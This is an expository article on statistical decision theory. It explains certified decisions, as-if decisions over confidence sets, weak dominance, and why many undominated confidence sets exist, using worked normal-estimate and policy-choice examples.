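# Why there is usually no single best certified decision: weak dominance and the many undominated confidence sets

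## What is a certified decision, and when is one better than another?

Statistical decision theory is the study of how to use data to choose actions when the outcome of each action depends on something unknown. Abraham Wald developed it between 1939 and 1950, treating a statistical procedure as a plan that assigns an action to every possible dataset. Applied researchers mostly did not follow him. In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2019) recounts how econometricians concentrated on estimates, tests and confidence intervals, and left open how anyone should act on them.

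A certified decision pairs a recommended action with an upper bound on its loss that holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, developed a theory of such pairs and argued that the purpose of statistical inference is to provide guarantees for decisions. Their running example is a programme that recommends neighbourhoods to low-income families. An analyst has noisy estimates of how well children do later in life if they grow up in each area, recommends some of the areas, and reports a lower bound on the outcomes there. Usually, no one pair of recommendation and guarantee is better than all the others. Andrews and Chen trace this to the close link between certificates and confidence sets, which are sets of parameter values, computed from the data, that probably contain the true value. Most problems have many confidence sets that no other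 confidence set improves on in every case.

### The decision problem

The analyst observes data Y and recommends an action a from a set 𝒜. How well the action turns out depends on an unknown parameter θ. A loss function L(a, θ) assigns a number to each pair of action and parameter value, and lower numbers are better. A benefit is a negative loss, so a gain of 3 is a loss of −3. A recommendation rule δ assigns an action δ(Y) to every possible dataset.

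The data come from a probability distribution P. In the simplest models, θ determines P. Andrews and Chen more generally let the true pair (θ, P) be any member of a set ℳ, so one value of θ can occur with different distributions, and one distribution can be compatible with several values of θ.

A finite sample rules out no candidate in ℳ, because even an improbable dataset is still possible. Manski contrasts this with the case economists imagine when they ask what observation could reveal in principle, where unlimited data would rule out some candidates. A guarantee for a finite sample must therefore hold under every candidate in ℳ.

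### From a confidence set to a certificate

A confidence set Θ̂(Y) contains the true parameter value with probability at least 1−α, whatever that value is. *Decision Theory* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the standard example of n independent normal observations with known standard deviation σ and sample mean X̄. The interval from X̄ − 1.96σ/√n to X̄ + 1.96σ/√n contains the true mean with probability 0.95. This probability is over repeated samples, which change the interval but not the true mean.

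A certificate carries this idea over from parameters to losses. For Andrews and Chen, R(Y) is a certificate for the rule δ at level 1−α if, for every (θ, P) in ℳ,

P( L(δ(Y), θ) ≤ R(Y) ) ≥ 1 − α.

The pair (δ, R) is then a certified decision. The data determine both the action and the bound, so both sides of the inner inequality are random, and the probability describes the procedure before the data are observed. After computing a particular certificate, the analyst can conclude that either the loss is no higher than the certificate or an event of probability at most α has occurred. In the second case, the certificate puts no limit on the loss.

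Any confidence set yields a certificate. Take a rule δ, and let R(Y) be the worst loss that the recommended action would incur at any parameter value in the set (formally the supremum, since a largest value need not exist). The proof has two lines. Whenever Θ̂(Y) contains the true θ, the true loss is among the losses over which R(Y) is the supremum, so it cannot exceed R(Y). Hence

P( L(δ(Y), θ) ≤ R(Y) ) ≥ P( θ ∈ Θ̂(Y) ) ≥ 1 − α.

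The argument holds however δ selects its action, so the analyst can pick the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the confidence set. This action, with that worst-case loss as its certificate, is the as-if decision. The name comes from Manski and refers to the analyst proceeding as if the set contained every value that θ could take. Andrews and Chen also prove a converse, that for any certified decision there is an as-if decision whose certificate is at least as tight.

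In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), Manski objects that Wald's theory does not justify shrinking the list of possible truths to those inside a confidence set. He is right about expected loss, because the true parameter value can lie outside the set, and the loss there can be enormous. The two-line proof still holds because it never assumes that θ lies in the set. It counts the samples in which θ lies outside the set among the fraction α in which the guarantee is allowed to fail. The guarantee therefore limits how often the loss exceeds a bound, but not by how much.

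### Two options and one margin

Suppose there are two options with unknown values θ1 and θ2, and two independent estimates, X1 ~ N(θ1, 1) and X2 ~ N(θ2, 9), so the standard errors are 1 and 3. The loss is minus the value of the chosen option, and α is 0.05. Such problems are common in policy work. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, start from the same model of normal estimates with known standard errors and apply their method to dividing a public budget among social programmes. They worry that the programme with the highest estimated return may rank first because of a large estimation error, while a close rival has a much more precise estimate.

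Separate 95% lower bounds for the two options do not resolve this worry. The bounds are X1 − 1.645 and X2 − 4.935, each 1.645 standard errors below its estimate. Suppose the analyst recommends the option with the larger bound and reports that bound. If θ1 = θ2, the reported bound exceeds their shared value whenever either bound does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, nearly twice the allowed 5%.

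The analyst needs a pair of bounds that both hold with probability 95%. As Chernozhukov and colleagues point out, bounds that hold for all options at once also hold for whichever option the analyst selects, so the selection needs no further correction. The simplest way to get such a pair is to subtract the same margin c from both estimates. Both bounds are then correct when X1 − θ1 ≤ c and X2 − θ2 ≤ c. Since the estimates are independent, this has probability Φ(c)Φ(c/3), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting the product to 0.95 gives c ≈ 4.935. Nearly all of the 5% error probability comes from option 2, because the estimate of option 1 overshoots by more than 4.935 less than once in a million samples.

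The corresponding confidence set consists of all pairs (θ1, θ2) with θ1 ≥ X1 − c and θ2 ≥ X2 − c. Over this set the worst-case loss of option 1 is c − X1 and that of option 2 is c − X2. The as-if decision therefore recommends the option with the larger estimate, with certificate

R = c − max(X1, X2).

This is the equal-margin rule. Economists call its way of choosing an option empirical welfare maximisation, or picking the winner. With X1 = 2 and X2 = 4, the rule recommends option 2 and certifies that the loss is at most 0.935. The guaranteed value is the certificate with its sign reversed, 4 − 4.935 = −0.935.

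When θ1 = θ2, the guarantee fails in exactly 5% of samples. When option 1 is far better than option 2, the rule nearly always recommends option 1 and subtracts almost five standard errors from a precise estimate. Failures then become very rare, and the guaranteed value is needlessly low. An analyst could divide the allowance for error differently between the options, and each division gives a rival certified decision.

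### Comparing two certificates

A user who cares about guarantees will prefer R to R̃ if R(Y) ≤ R̃(Y) for every dataset. Andrews and Chen extend the comparison to certificates whose order varies from one dataset to another by comparing their distributions. A certified decision (δ, R) weakly dominates another one (δ̃, R̃) of the same level if

P( R(Y) ≥ r ) ≤ P( R̃(Y) ≥ r )

for every number r and every possible truth. Under each truth, in other words, R is no more likely than R̃ to reach any given height. Probability theorists know this relation as first-order stochastic dominance, here with ties allowed.

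The condition is demanding, but it tells a user a lot when it holds. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, give two standard equivalents, one in terms of quantiles and one in terms of the averages of increasing functions. For certificates, these imply that the dominating certificate's mean and every quantile, including the median, are no higher than its rival's. The expected value of any penalty that grows with R is also no higher, so users who disagree about how bad a high certificate is will still agree on the ranking.

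For the equal-margin rule the relevant probability has a closed form. The certificate is at least r exactly when neither estimate exceeds c − r, so

P( R ≥ r ) = Φ(c − r − θ1) · Φ((c − r − θ2)/3).

Suppose a cautious analyst makes the same recommendations with a margin of c + 1. This case is easy to compare because both factors rise for every r and under every truth, so the equal-margin rule weakly dominates the rule with the larger margin.

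An analyst could instead ignore option 2, always recommend option 1, and report the guaranteed value X1 − 1.645. This too is a valid certified decision. On the data above, its guaranteed value is 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, compared with −0.935 for the equal-margin rule. If the true values are θ1 = 10 and θ2 = 0, the median guaranteed value is 8.355 for the analyst who always recommends option 1 and about 5.065 for the equal-margin rule. If the true values are θ1 = 0 and θ2 = 10, the analyst's median falls to −1.645, while the equal-margin rule's is still about 5.065. For one decision to weakly dominate the other, its median would have to be at least as high in both cases, but each decision has the higher median in one case. The two are therefore incomparable, and more data of the same kind would not change this, because the comparison already averages over every dataset that could arise.

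### Dominance in Wald's theory and in games

Wald compared rules by their risk, meaning the expected loss of the recommended action under a given truth. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) applied results from game theory on two-player zero-sum games to the statistician's problem. Robbins (1951), reviewing Wald's book of the same title, noted that in this analogy the statistician controls the rule and Nature controls the truth, but that there is little reason to think the truth is chosen to make the statistician lose.

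In Wald's theory, one rule dominates another if its risk is at least as low under every truth and strictly lower under at least one. Weak dominance in game theory also requires a strict improvement in at least one case. In the textbook *Game Theory*, Bonanno (2015) says that strategy a weakly dominates strategy b if a's payoff is at least as high as b's whatever the other players do, and higher in at least one situation. Strategies with the same payoff in every situation are equivalent. In his example, a player has four strategies and the opponent has three replies. Against those replies, A and C both have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, B has 2, 1 and 0, and D has 2, 0 and 0. B weakly dominates D because it does better against one reply and equally well against the other two. A and C are equivalent, and each is at least as good as every other strategy against every reply. Bonanno reserves "dominant"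 for strategies like these and uses "dominates" to compare a strategy with a particular rival.

Andrews and Chen's definition of weak dominance doesn't require a strict improvement, so every certified decision weakly dominates itself, and two certified decisions can weakly dominate each other. One certified decision beats another if it weakly dominates it and P(R ≥ r) is strictly smaller for some r under some truth. A certified decision is undominated, or admissible, if no other beats it.

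More importantly, the two theories compare different quantities. Wald's theory compares risk, which is an average of actual losses. Weak dominance compares the bounds that certified decisions report, and actual losses matter only because those bounds must be valid. For example, the padded version of the equal-margin rule makes the same recommendations as the original, so the two have the same risk under every truth and are equivalent by Wald's criterion, even though the original's certificate is plainly better.

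These comparisons still share one logical form. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, treat dominance among strategies and stochastic dominance among monetary lotteries as instances of the same idea, that one choice dominates another if it does better across a whole range of situations. In a game, the situations can be beliefs about the other players. In Wald's theory, they are the possible truths. For certified decisions, each situation combines a possible truth with a threshold r, so there are very many situations in which two rules can disagree.

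### Undominated does not mean best

A certified decision is best if it weakly dominates every other one. Being undominated is a far weaker property. Five invented rules, with their expected losses under two possible truths, are enough to show the difference.

| Rule | Expected loss under truth 1 | Expected loss under truth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 |

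B and E both dominate D. The other four rules, A, B, C and E, are undominated within the table. None of them is best, because a best rule would need an expected loss of at most 1 under both truths, and no rule in the table has that. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) represents each rule as a point whose coordinates are its expected losses under each truth. The undominated rules form the lower boundary of the set of attainable points, and a best rule exists only if that boundary is a single point, lowest on every axis.

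Robbins discusses a realistic case from Wald's own subject, two estimates of an unknown proportion θ from N trials. The usual estimate, the observed share of successes, has an expected squared error of θ(1−θ)/N. The estimate that minimises the worst case has a constant expected squared error of 1/[2(1+√N)]². With 100 trials, that constant is about 0.0021, while the usual estimate's error is 0.0025 at θ = 0.5 and 0.0009 at θ = 0.1. The usual estimate is therefore worse in the middle of the range and much better near the ends, so neither estimate dominates the other. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) describes this as the general situation, with dominance settling only the clear-cut cases. Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order.

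An undominated rule is not always preferable to a dominated one. In the table, A is undominated and D is dominated, but D has the lower expected loss under truth 2, so A does not dominate D. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, warns students that knowing of some admissible rule is no reason to abandon an inadmissible one, because the rule that dominates it may be a different one. The dominating rule may also be a mixture. Tossing a fair coin between A and C gives an expected loss of 2.5 under either truth, which is lower than D's under both, although neither A nor C dominates D alone.

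There is usually no single best rule, so in Wald's theory the statistician looks for a set of rules that is safe to choose from. A class of rules is complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside does at least as well under every truth and strictly better under at least one. It is essentially complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside does at least as well under every truth. In the table, A, B and C form an essentially complete class, but not a complete one, because E lies outside it and B only equals E. Adding E makes the class complete, and replacing B with E gives another essentially complete class of the same size.

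A statistician can safely limit the search to an essentially complete class, but that class may be enormous. Wald's main theorem establishes such a class for a very wide range of problems, and Robbins observed that even the smallest class of this kind "will usually be so large that further reduction is necessary". Manski and Tetenov report that there is still no consensus on how to choose within it. Undominated rules also do not always exist. In an example from Duanmu and Roy, the statistician picks a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1, and the loss is that number. Half of any number picked would give a smaller loss, so every choice is dominated.

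### Different actions, equal certificates

Two rules in Wald's theory tie when their risks agree under every truth, as B and E do in the table, and the statistician can drop either one without increasing the expected loss. Dropping one of two tied certified decisions is less safe, because they tie whenever their certificates have the same distribution under every truth, whatever the rules recommend.

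Two rules can also have the same certificate but different risks. The padded rule was the opposite case, with the same risk as the original and a worse certificate. For an example, we can add a third option to the running example, with value θ2 + η, where η is an unknown bonus that is never negative and on which there are no data. The new rule recommends option 3 whenever the equal-margin rule would recommend option 2, and is otherwise the same, including its certificate. The certificate remains valid because option 3 is worth at least as much as option 2 under every truth. The reported numbers are the same on every dataset, so the two rules weakly dominate each other. But the new rule has lower expected loss whenever η is positive, so it dominates the old one by Wald's criterion.

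Tied certificates can give different results on the same data. Suppose two laboratories measure θ1 independently and equally precisely, and a lower bound is computed the same way from each laboratory's estimate. The two bounds have the same distribution under every possible truth, but their values will almost always differ.

Ties of this sort are a source of non-uniqueness separate from incomparability. Incomparability can mean that no certified decision is best, but even when a best certificate exists, ties can leave the recommended action open. Andrews and Chen give an extreme example in which losses lie between 0 and 1. A certificate that always equals 1 is then valid for every rule, so all the recommendations an analyst could attach to it tie, including those certain to be wrong.

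## Why does every certified decision lead back to a confidence set?

Every confidence set yields a certificate, as the two-line proof showed. By the converse mentioned earlier, the first theorem in *Certified Decisions*, no other method of obtaining guarantees can do better than as-if decisions. This includes choosing an action first and bounding its loss afterwards, as much recent work on estimated winners does.

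### As-if decisions before the theorem

The idea of acting on a confidence set goes back at least to Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s. In a 1977 passage that Andrews and Chen quote, Neyman tells the user to compute the interval and then "assert (or act on the assumption)" that the parameter lies in it.

Manski, who named as-if decisions, defined them more broadly. The user might maximise average welfare over the set, maximise the lowest welfare, or minimise the largest regret, the shortfall from the best action. As-if decisions are attractive mainly for practical reasons, since the user chooses only one action, for the dataset at hand, while in Wald's theory the statistician has to search over whole rules. *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (Manski, 2019) adds that policymakers often see published estimates and sets but not the data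 behind them, so they can't use any other kind of rule.

Manski did not recommend confidence sets for this purpose. He called the welfare consequences of using them an open question and expected more progress if researchers stopped fixing the coverage probability in advance. Andrews and Chen keep the probability fixed and study certificates instead of average welfare. Their loss L can be regret, so their results also apply to Manski's regret version.

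### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that, for each θ, the losses of the available actions are bounded below. For any certified decision (δ̃, R̃) of level 1−α and any ε > 0, there is then a confidence set of the same level and an action whose worst-case loss R over that set is within ε of the lowest possible and satisfies R(Y) ≤ R̃(Y) on every dataset Y.

The proof starts by inverting the certificate. Collect all the parameter values at which the certificate would be correct:

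Θ̂(Y) = { θ : L(δ̃(Y), θ) ≤ R̃(Y) }.

The true θ belongs to this set exactly when the original certificate holds. The two events are the same, so they have the same probability:

P( θ ∈ Θ̂(Y) ) = P( L(δ̃(Y), θ) ≤ R̃(Y) ) ≥ 1 − α.

Hence Θ̂ is a confidence set of level 1−α. By construction, the originally recommended action has a loss of at most R̃(Y) at every value in the set, so its worst-case loss over the set is also at most R̃(Y). Now let the analyst choose the action afresh to minimise worst-case loss over Θ̂(Y). The original action is still available, so the minimum cannot exceed its worst-case loss:

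inf over a of sup over Θ̂(Y) of L(a, θ) ≤ sup over Θ̂(Y) of L(δ̃(Y), θ) ≤ R̃(Y).

The new certificate is therefore no looser than the old one on any dataset, which is more than weak dominance requires.

The proof is complete if a best action exists, but one may not. In Duanmu and Roy's example, the loss is whatever positive number the statistician picks, so a smaller loss is always available. The theorem therefore allows the as-if action's worst-case loss to exceed the infimum by up to ε. Switching to an arbitrary action within ε of the infimum could loosen the certificate. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the original rule recommends 0.01, the analyst might switch to 0.1. To avoid this, Andrews and Chen keep the original action if it is already within ε of the infimum, and otherwise switch to one that is, which must have a lower worst-case loss. With finitely many actions, as in the two-option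 example, a minimum exists and ε is unnecessary.

The inverted set may be empty on some datasets. This happens when R̃(Y) is lower than the recommended action's loss at every θ, so the certificate is certainly wrong. Andrews and Chen then keep the action and set R = −∞, the usual convention for a supremum over an empty set. This is formally an improvement, although nobody could use the resulting certificate. If the set is not empty, the assumption about losses ensures that the lowest worst-case loss is not −∞.

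The new certificate can equal the old one. One example is the analyst who always recommends option 1 and reports the certificate 1.645 − X1. The loss is −θ1, so the inverted set contains every pair with θ1 ≥ X1 − 1.645, whatever the value of θ2. Option 2 could be arbitrarily bad over this set, so the as-if decision is again option 1 with the same certificate.

In other problems, the as-if decision has a higher guaranteed value than the original decision. Suppose the analyst also knows that option 2 is worth at least 1 more than option 1. If X1 = 2, the original guaranteed value is 0.355. The inverted set contains only pairs with θ1 ≥ 0.355 and θ2 ≥ θ1 + 1, so the as-if decision is option 2, with a guaranteed value of 1.355.

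### A dominated way to certify the winner

Andrews and Chen use weak dominance to reject one procedure from the literature on winners. The procedure addresses a defect of the equal-margin rule, whose margin of 4.935 comes almost entirely from the noisier estimate. Adding a third option with a standard error of 10 would raise the margin to about 16.4, even for the precisely estimated option 1.

Statisticians avoid this by studentizing, which means measuring each error in units of its own standard error. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes the projection interval of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, whose margin, in standard errors, is the 1−α quantile of the largest of n standard normal variables. For two independent estimates, this quantile c* solves Φ(c*)² = 0.95, which gives c* ≈ 1.955. The margins are then proportional to the standard errors, 1.955 for option 1 and 5.864 for option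 2. Adding the noisy third option would raise c* only to about 2.12.

The confidence set now consists of all pairs with θ1 ≥ X1 − 1.955 and θ2 ≥ X2 − 5.864. Suppose again that X1 = 2 and X2 = 4, so the two lower bounds are about 0.05 and −1.86. An analyst who picks the option with the higher estimate recommends option 2 and can guarantee only about −1.86. The as-if decision over the same set is option 1, which guarantees about 0.05.

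The as-if rule never reports a lower guaranteed value than the certified winner, because it reports the larger of the two bounds and the winner's bound is one of them. It reports a higher value whenever X2 exceeds X1 by less than 3.909, the difference between the margins. If the two options are equally good, this happens in about 39% of samples. The probability of this is positive under every truth, so the as-if rule beats the certified winner under every truth.

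The as-if rule is a case of the rule that Chernozhukov and colleagues propose for choosing among policies. In their diagram, each option is a point with its standard error on the horizontal axis and its estimate on the vertical axis. A line of slope k through a point meets the vertical axis at the estimate minus k standard errors, and the analyst picks the option whose line meets the axis highest. In the example, the points are (1, 2) and (3, 4), so any slope above 1 favours option 1. Picking the winner corresponds to a slope of 0, but certifying it here takes a slope of 1.955, and the certified winner does badly because these slopes differ.

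This argument is about certificates. For actual losses, Chernozhukov and colleagues have a separate bound on regret that holds with high probability. If the analyst picks the winner, the bound depends on the largest standard error among all the options. If the penalty for imprecision is large enough, it depends only on the smallest standard error among the best options. But these are upper bounds, and the as-if rule does not have lower regret under every truth. If option 2 is better by 2, picking the winner selects it in about 74% of samples and the as-if rule in about 27%. If option 1 is better, the as-if rule makes the right choice more often, so neither rule dominates the other by Wald's criterion.

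### Dominated rules inside the as-if class

The certified winner is itself an as-if decision, but for a larger confidence set, as Andrews and Chen note in a footnote. Inverting its certificate on the data above gives all pairs with θ2 ≥ −1.86, with no restriction on θ1. Option 1 could be arbitrarily bad over this set, so the as-if decision is option 2 with a guaranteed value of −1.86, which is what the analyst started with. The inversion discards the lower bound on option 1. The analyst would therefore never have found the better rule by following the proof of the theorem. They found it by using a smaller set that they already had and that was also valid.

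If one confidence set lies inside another on every dataset, no action has a higher worst-case loss over the smaller set, so the minimum worst-case loss is no higher. The cautious analyst's rule with a margin of c + 1 is also an as-if decision, over a set that contains the equal-margin set, and it too is dominated. By the theorem, the as-if decisions form an essentially complete class, but many of the rules in that class are still bad choices.

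The theorem does not rank two confidence sets when neither contains the other. For example, the equal-margin set has a lower bound for option 1 than the proportional-margin set, but a higher bound for option 2. When the true values are θ1 = 10 and θ2 = 0, the median guaranteed value is about 8.05 for the as-if rule with proportional margins and 5.07 for the equal-margin rule. When they are θ1 = 0 and θ2 = 10, the medians are about 4.14 and 5.07. The two rules are therefore incomparable. To choose between them, the analyst has to choose between their confidence sets, and most problems have many undominated sets.

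### Which values the set has to cover

In some problems, even unlimited data would leave several values of θ possible, which econometricians call the identified set. The theorem still holds in these problems. The confidence set must contain the true θ with probability 1−α, but it need not contain the whole identified set, because the guarantee is about the loss at the true θ.

*Set Coverage and Robust Policy* (Henry and Onatski, 2012) shows that a cautious planner may want more. In its example, half the population is female and half is talented, and the data cannot reveal whether all the talented people are women or all of them are men. The planner can offer education to women only, to men only, or to everyone. Teaching a talented person brings a benefit of B, while teaching an untalented person or failing to teach a talented one brings a loss of B. Offering education to everyone therefore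 yields an average of 0 per person in either case. Offering it to women only yields an average of B/2 if the talented are women and −B if they are men.

Suppose the confidence set omits the possibility that the talented are men. The as-if planner then offers education only to women and reports a guaranteed value of B/2. The set omits each possibility with probability at most α, but the probability that it omits one or the other can be as high as 2α. The planner's guarantee can therefore fail too often if it must hold for both possibilities, but not if it must hold only for the true one.

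Andrews and Chen's theory works for either aim. A planner who wants protection against the whole identified set can define an action's loss as its worst loss over that set. A valid certificate for this loss requires a confidence set that covers the entire identified set.

### The same result for predictions

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) contains a close predecessor of the theorem. The paper is dated nineteen days before the first version of *Certified Decisions*, and Andrews and Chen say they found their result independently. Kiyani and colleagues study predictions about individual cases. For instance, a doctor sees a patient's features X and must choose a treatment without knowing the diagnosis Y. A prediction set is a set of diagnoses, computed from X, that contains the patient's actual diagnosis with probability at least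 1−α.

Suppose a patient has one of three diagnoses, with known probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%. Treatment A has a benefit of 10, 8 or 0 for these diagnoses, respectively, and treatment B always has a benefit of 7. With 95% confidence, the doctor can guarantee a benefit of 8 from treatment A, since its benefit is at least 8 with probability 96%. The doctor gets the same answer by forming a prediction set from the first two diagnoses and choosing the treatment with the best worst case over that set. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) proves that, in general, the largest benefit an action can guarantee with probability at least 1−α equals its highest worst-case benefit across all sets of outcomes with at least that probability.

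Kiyani and colleagues prove a version for a whole population of patients. They compare two problems. In one, the doctor chooses a treatment policy a(X) and a guaranteed benefit ν(X) to make the average of ν(X) as high as possible, subject to

P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ) ≥ 1 − α,

where u is the benefit. In the other, the doctor chooses prediction sets with coverage 1−α, takes the treatment with the best worst case over each set, and again maximises the average guaranteed benefit. Their Theorem 2.3 establishes that the two problems have the same optimal value and that a solution to either yields a solution to the other.

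Their proof uses the same inversion, collecting the diagnoses y for which u(a(x), y) ≥ ν(x), but handles empty sets differently. No sensible guarantee exceeds the highest benefit that any treatment could have for any diagnosis, so they fill each empty set with a diagnosis for which some treatment attains that benefit. This cannot lower the coverage, and it keeps the guarantee finite.

The two theorems calculate the probability of coverage over different things. Kiyani and colleagues calculate it over patients and diagnoses together, so coverage may fall below 95% for some kinds of patient if it is higher for others. Andrews and Chen hold the parameter fixed, let only the data vary, and require coverage for every possible value of the parameter.

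Kiyani and colleagues also use a different criterion, judging a certificate by its average under a single distribution, which the doctor may not know. They can therefore rank any two certificates, and they derive a formula for the optimal prediction sets. Andrews and Chen compare certificates by their whole distributions under every truth. This relies on fewer value judgements but leaves many pairs unranked.

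### Certificates based on e-values

Andrews and Chen also study a guarantee that, unlike an ordinary certificate, takes into account how far the loss exceeds the bound. They assume that losses are never negative and need no upper limit. An E-certificate for the rule δ is a nonnegative number R(Y), computed from the data, such that for every (θ, P) in ℳ,

E[ L(δ(Y), θ) / R(Y) ] ≤ 1,

where the expectation is under P. The loss may exceed R(Y), but on average it is no more than 100% of it. By Markov's inequality, the loss is then at most R(Y)/α with probability at least 1−α, so an E-certificate of 1 implies an ordinary 95% certificate of 20. The largest expected loss that a rule has under any truth is also an E-certificate, one that is the same for every dataset.

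In this theory, e-variables take the place of confidence sets. An e-variable for θ is a nonnegative quantity E(Y, θ), computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if θ is the true value. We can think of it as the payoff from a one-dollar bet against θ. The bet makes no profit on average if θ is true, so a large payoff is evidence against θ.

Peter Grünwald's procedure starts with an e-variable E(Y, θ) for every θ. The analyst divides each loss L(a, θ) by E(Y, θ) and chooses the action δ(Y) whose largest ratio over θ is smallest. This discounts losses at parameter values that the data make implausible, whereas a confidence set keeps some values at full weight and drops the rest. The largest ratio for the chosen action, R(Y), is an E-certificate because L(δ(Y), θ)/R(Y) never exceeds E(Y, θ), which has an expected value of at most 1 at the true θ.

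Andrews and Chen prove that these decisions are essentially complete among E-certified decisions. Start from any E-certified decision (δ̃, R̃) and define

E(Y, θ) = L(δ̃(Y), θ) / R̃(Y).

This is an e-variable for each θ, because the definition of an E-certificate requires its expected value to be at most 1. Dividing the loss of the original action by E(Y, θ) gives R̃(Y) wherever that loss is positive and 0 elsewhere, with 0/0 counted as 0. The worst case for the original action is therefore at most R̃(Y), and minimising over actions cannot raise this worst case. If no action attains the minimum, an allowance of ε works as before.

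This theorem also leaves the choice of e-variables open. For option 1 in the running example, exp(c(X1 − θ1) − c²/2) is an e-variable for any fixed c. With X1 = 2, setting c = 1 multiplies the loss at θ1 = 0 by about 0.22 and leaves the loss at θ1 = 1.5 unchanged. Setting c = 2 multiplies these losses by about 0.14 and 2.7, respectively. The larger c therefore gives less weight to losses at values far below the estimate and more to losses at values just below it.

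## Why are there so many undominated confidence sets?

Andrews and Chen take it as known that most problems have many undominated confidence sets. Many exist because a confidence set amounts to a separate hypothesis test of each parameter value, and most values have many tests that no other test improves on. An analyst can combine these tests freely, and each combination gives a different undominated set.

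### One test for each parameter value

A test of a value t splits the possible datasets into an acceptance region A(t) and a rejection region. It has level α if it rejects t with probability at most α when t is the true value. Suppose the analyst has fixed one such test for every t. After observing the data y, the analyst can collect the values that the tests accept:

C(y) = { t : y ∈ A(t) }.

This step is called test inversion. Since t belongs to C(Y) exactly when Y falls in A(t), C contains the true value with probability at least 1−α, whatever that value is. Conversely, any confidence set C of level 1−α defines a level-α test for each t, which accepts t when C(Y) contains t, so confidence sets and families of tests correspond one to one.

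The level requirement applies to each test separately, so an analyst can test t = 0 one way and t = 1 another, and the confidence set formed by inverting the tests is still valid.

False coverage is the probability that C(Y) contains t when the true value is some other θ. This happens when the test of t accepts t although θ is true, so its probability is one minus the test's power against θ. A test is admissible if no other test of the same level has at least as much power against every alternative and more against at least one. Owen (2009) takes this definition, in *Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited*, from a 1954 paper by Allan Birnbaum.

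If every test in the family is admissible, then no other confidence set of the same level has false coverage that is at least as low everywhere and lower somewhere. If there were such a set, it would contain some wrong value t less often when the truth is some θ. Its test of t would then have more power against θ and at least as much against every other alternative, so the original test of t would be inadmissible.

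There are therefore at least as many undominated sets as ways of picking one admissible test for each value. With two admissible tests for each of 20 possible values, there would be at least 2²⁰ undominated sets, more than a million. In most problems, both the values and the tests form a continuum.

### Spending functions

The simplest such problem has one observation Y ~ N(θ, 1). A test of θ = t can reject when Y is too low, too high, or either. Let w(t) be the share of α that the analyst assigns to low values of Y, so that the test rejects for low Y with probability αw(t) and for high Y with probability α(1−w(t)). *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016) describes confidence sets through this function, and *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for linear regression coefficients* (Hoff and Yu, 2017) calls it the spending function.

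Write z(p) for the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The acceptance region for t runs from t − z(1−αw(t)) to t + z(1−α(1−w(t))), and inverting these tests gives

C_w(Y) = { t : Y − z(1−α(1−w(t))) < t < Y + z(1−αw(t)) }.

If θ is the true value, θ − Y is a standard normal variable. It lies below the upper limit z(1−αw(θ)) with probability 1 − αw(θ), and below the lower limit −z(1−α(1−w(θ))) with probability α(1−w(θ)). The coverage is the difference:

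(1 − αw(θ)) − α(1 − w(θ)) = 1 − α.

The spending function w cancels, so every choice of w gives the same coverage. At the 95% level, setting w = 1/2 everywhere gives the usual interval, Y ± 1.96. Setting w = 0 everywhere gives the lower bound Y − 1.645, and w = 1 gives the upper bound Y + 1.645.

All these tests are admissible. Suppose w(t) is strictly between 0 and 1, and a rival test of the same level has at least as much power everywhere. Power varies smoothly with the true value in this model, so the rival must also reject t with probability exactly α when t is true, and the two power curves must have the same slope there. Among all tests with a given rejection probability and slope at t, the one whose acceptance region is an interval has the highest power against every other value, by a standard extension of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical result on most powerful tests. The rival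 therefore has no more power anywhere. If w(t) is 0 or 1, no other test of the same level has as much power against values on one side of t. Hence every spending function gives a set that is undominated in false coverage.

Some of these sets have gaps. C_w is always an interval if w never falls as t rises, because both ends of the acceptance region then move up with t. If w falls somewhere, C_w can have a gap. Hoff and Yu prove that any such w produces a gap with positive probability when the standard error has to be estimated. For an extreme example with a known standard error, let w be 1 for negative t and 0 for all other t. If Y = 3, the 95% set contains every negative number and every number above 1.355, but nothing from 0 to 1.355. Nobody would want to report this set, but it has exact coverage and is undominated in false coverage. When the true value is 3, it contains the wrong value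 1 with probability 0.36, compared with 0.48 for the usual interval.

Other unequal choices have a practical purpose. Medical researchers mostly want to know whether a treatment helps, and by how much. Frostig, Panagiotou and colleagues (2024), in *Direction-Preferring Confidence Intervals*, therefore test positive and non-positive effects differently. In the simplest version of their interval, w is 1/2 for positive t and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 1.8 then gives an interval from 0 to 3.76 that excludes 0 itself, so the researcher can conclude that the effect is positive. The usual interval starts at −0.16, so it includes both negative and positive effects. The drawback of the new interval is that its upper end can be much higher when the estimate is negative. At Y = −5, it extends up to 0, while the usual one stops at −3.04.

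### Expected length and Pratt's interval

People who use intervals often judge them by their length, which is closely tied to false coverage. The length of C(Y) is the integral, over all t, of a function that equals 1 when t is in the set and 0 otherwise. Taking expectations and exchanging the order of integration, as *Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (2015) does in one line, gives

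E_θ[ length of C(Y) ] = ∫ P_θ( t ∈ C(Y) ) dt.

Cortinovis and Caron (2024), in *Bayes-assisted Confidence Regions*, call this the Ghosh–Pratt identity, after two papers from 1961. The true value is a single point and adds nothing to the integral, so expected length is the probability of covering a wrong value, integrated over all wrong values. With several parameters, the same holds for area and volume.

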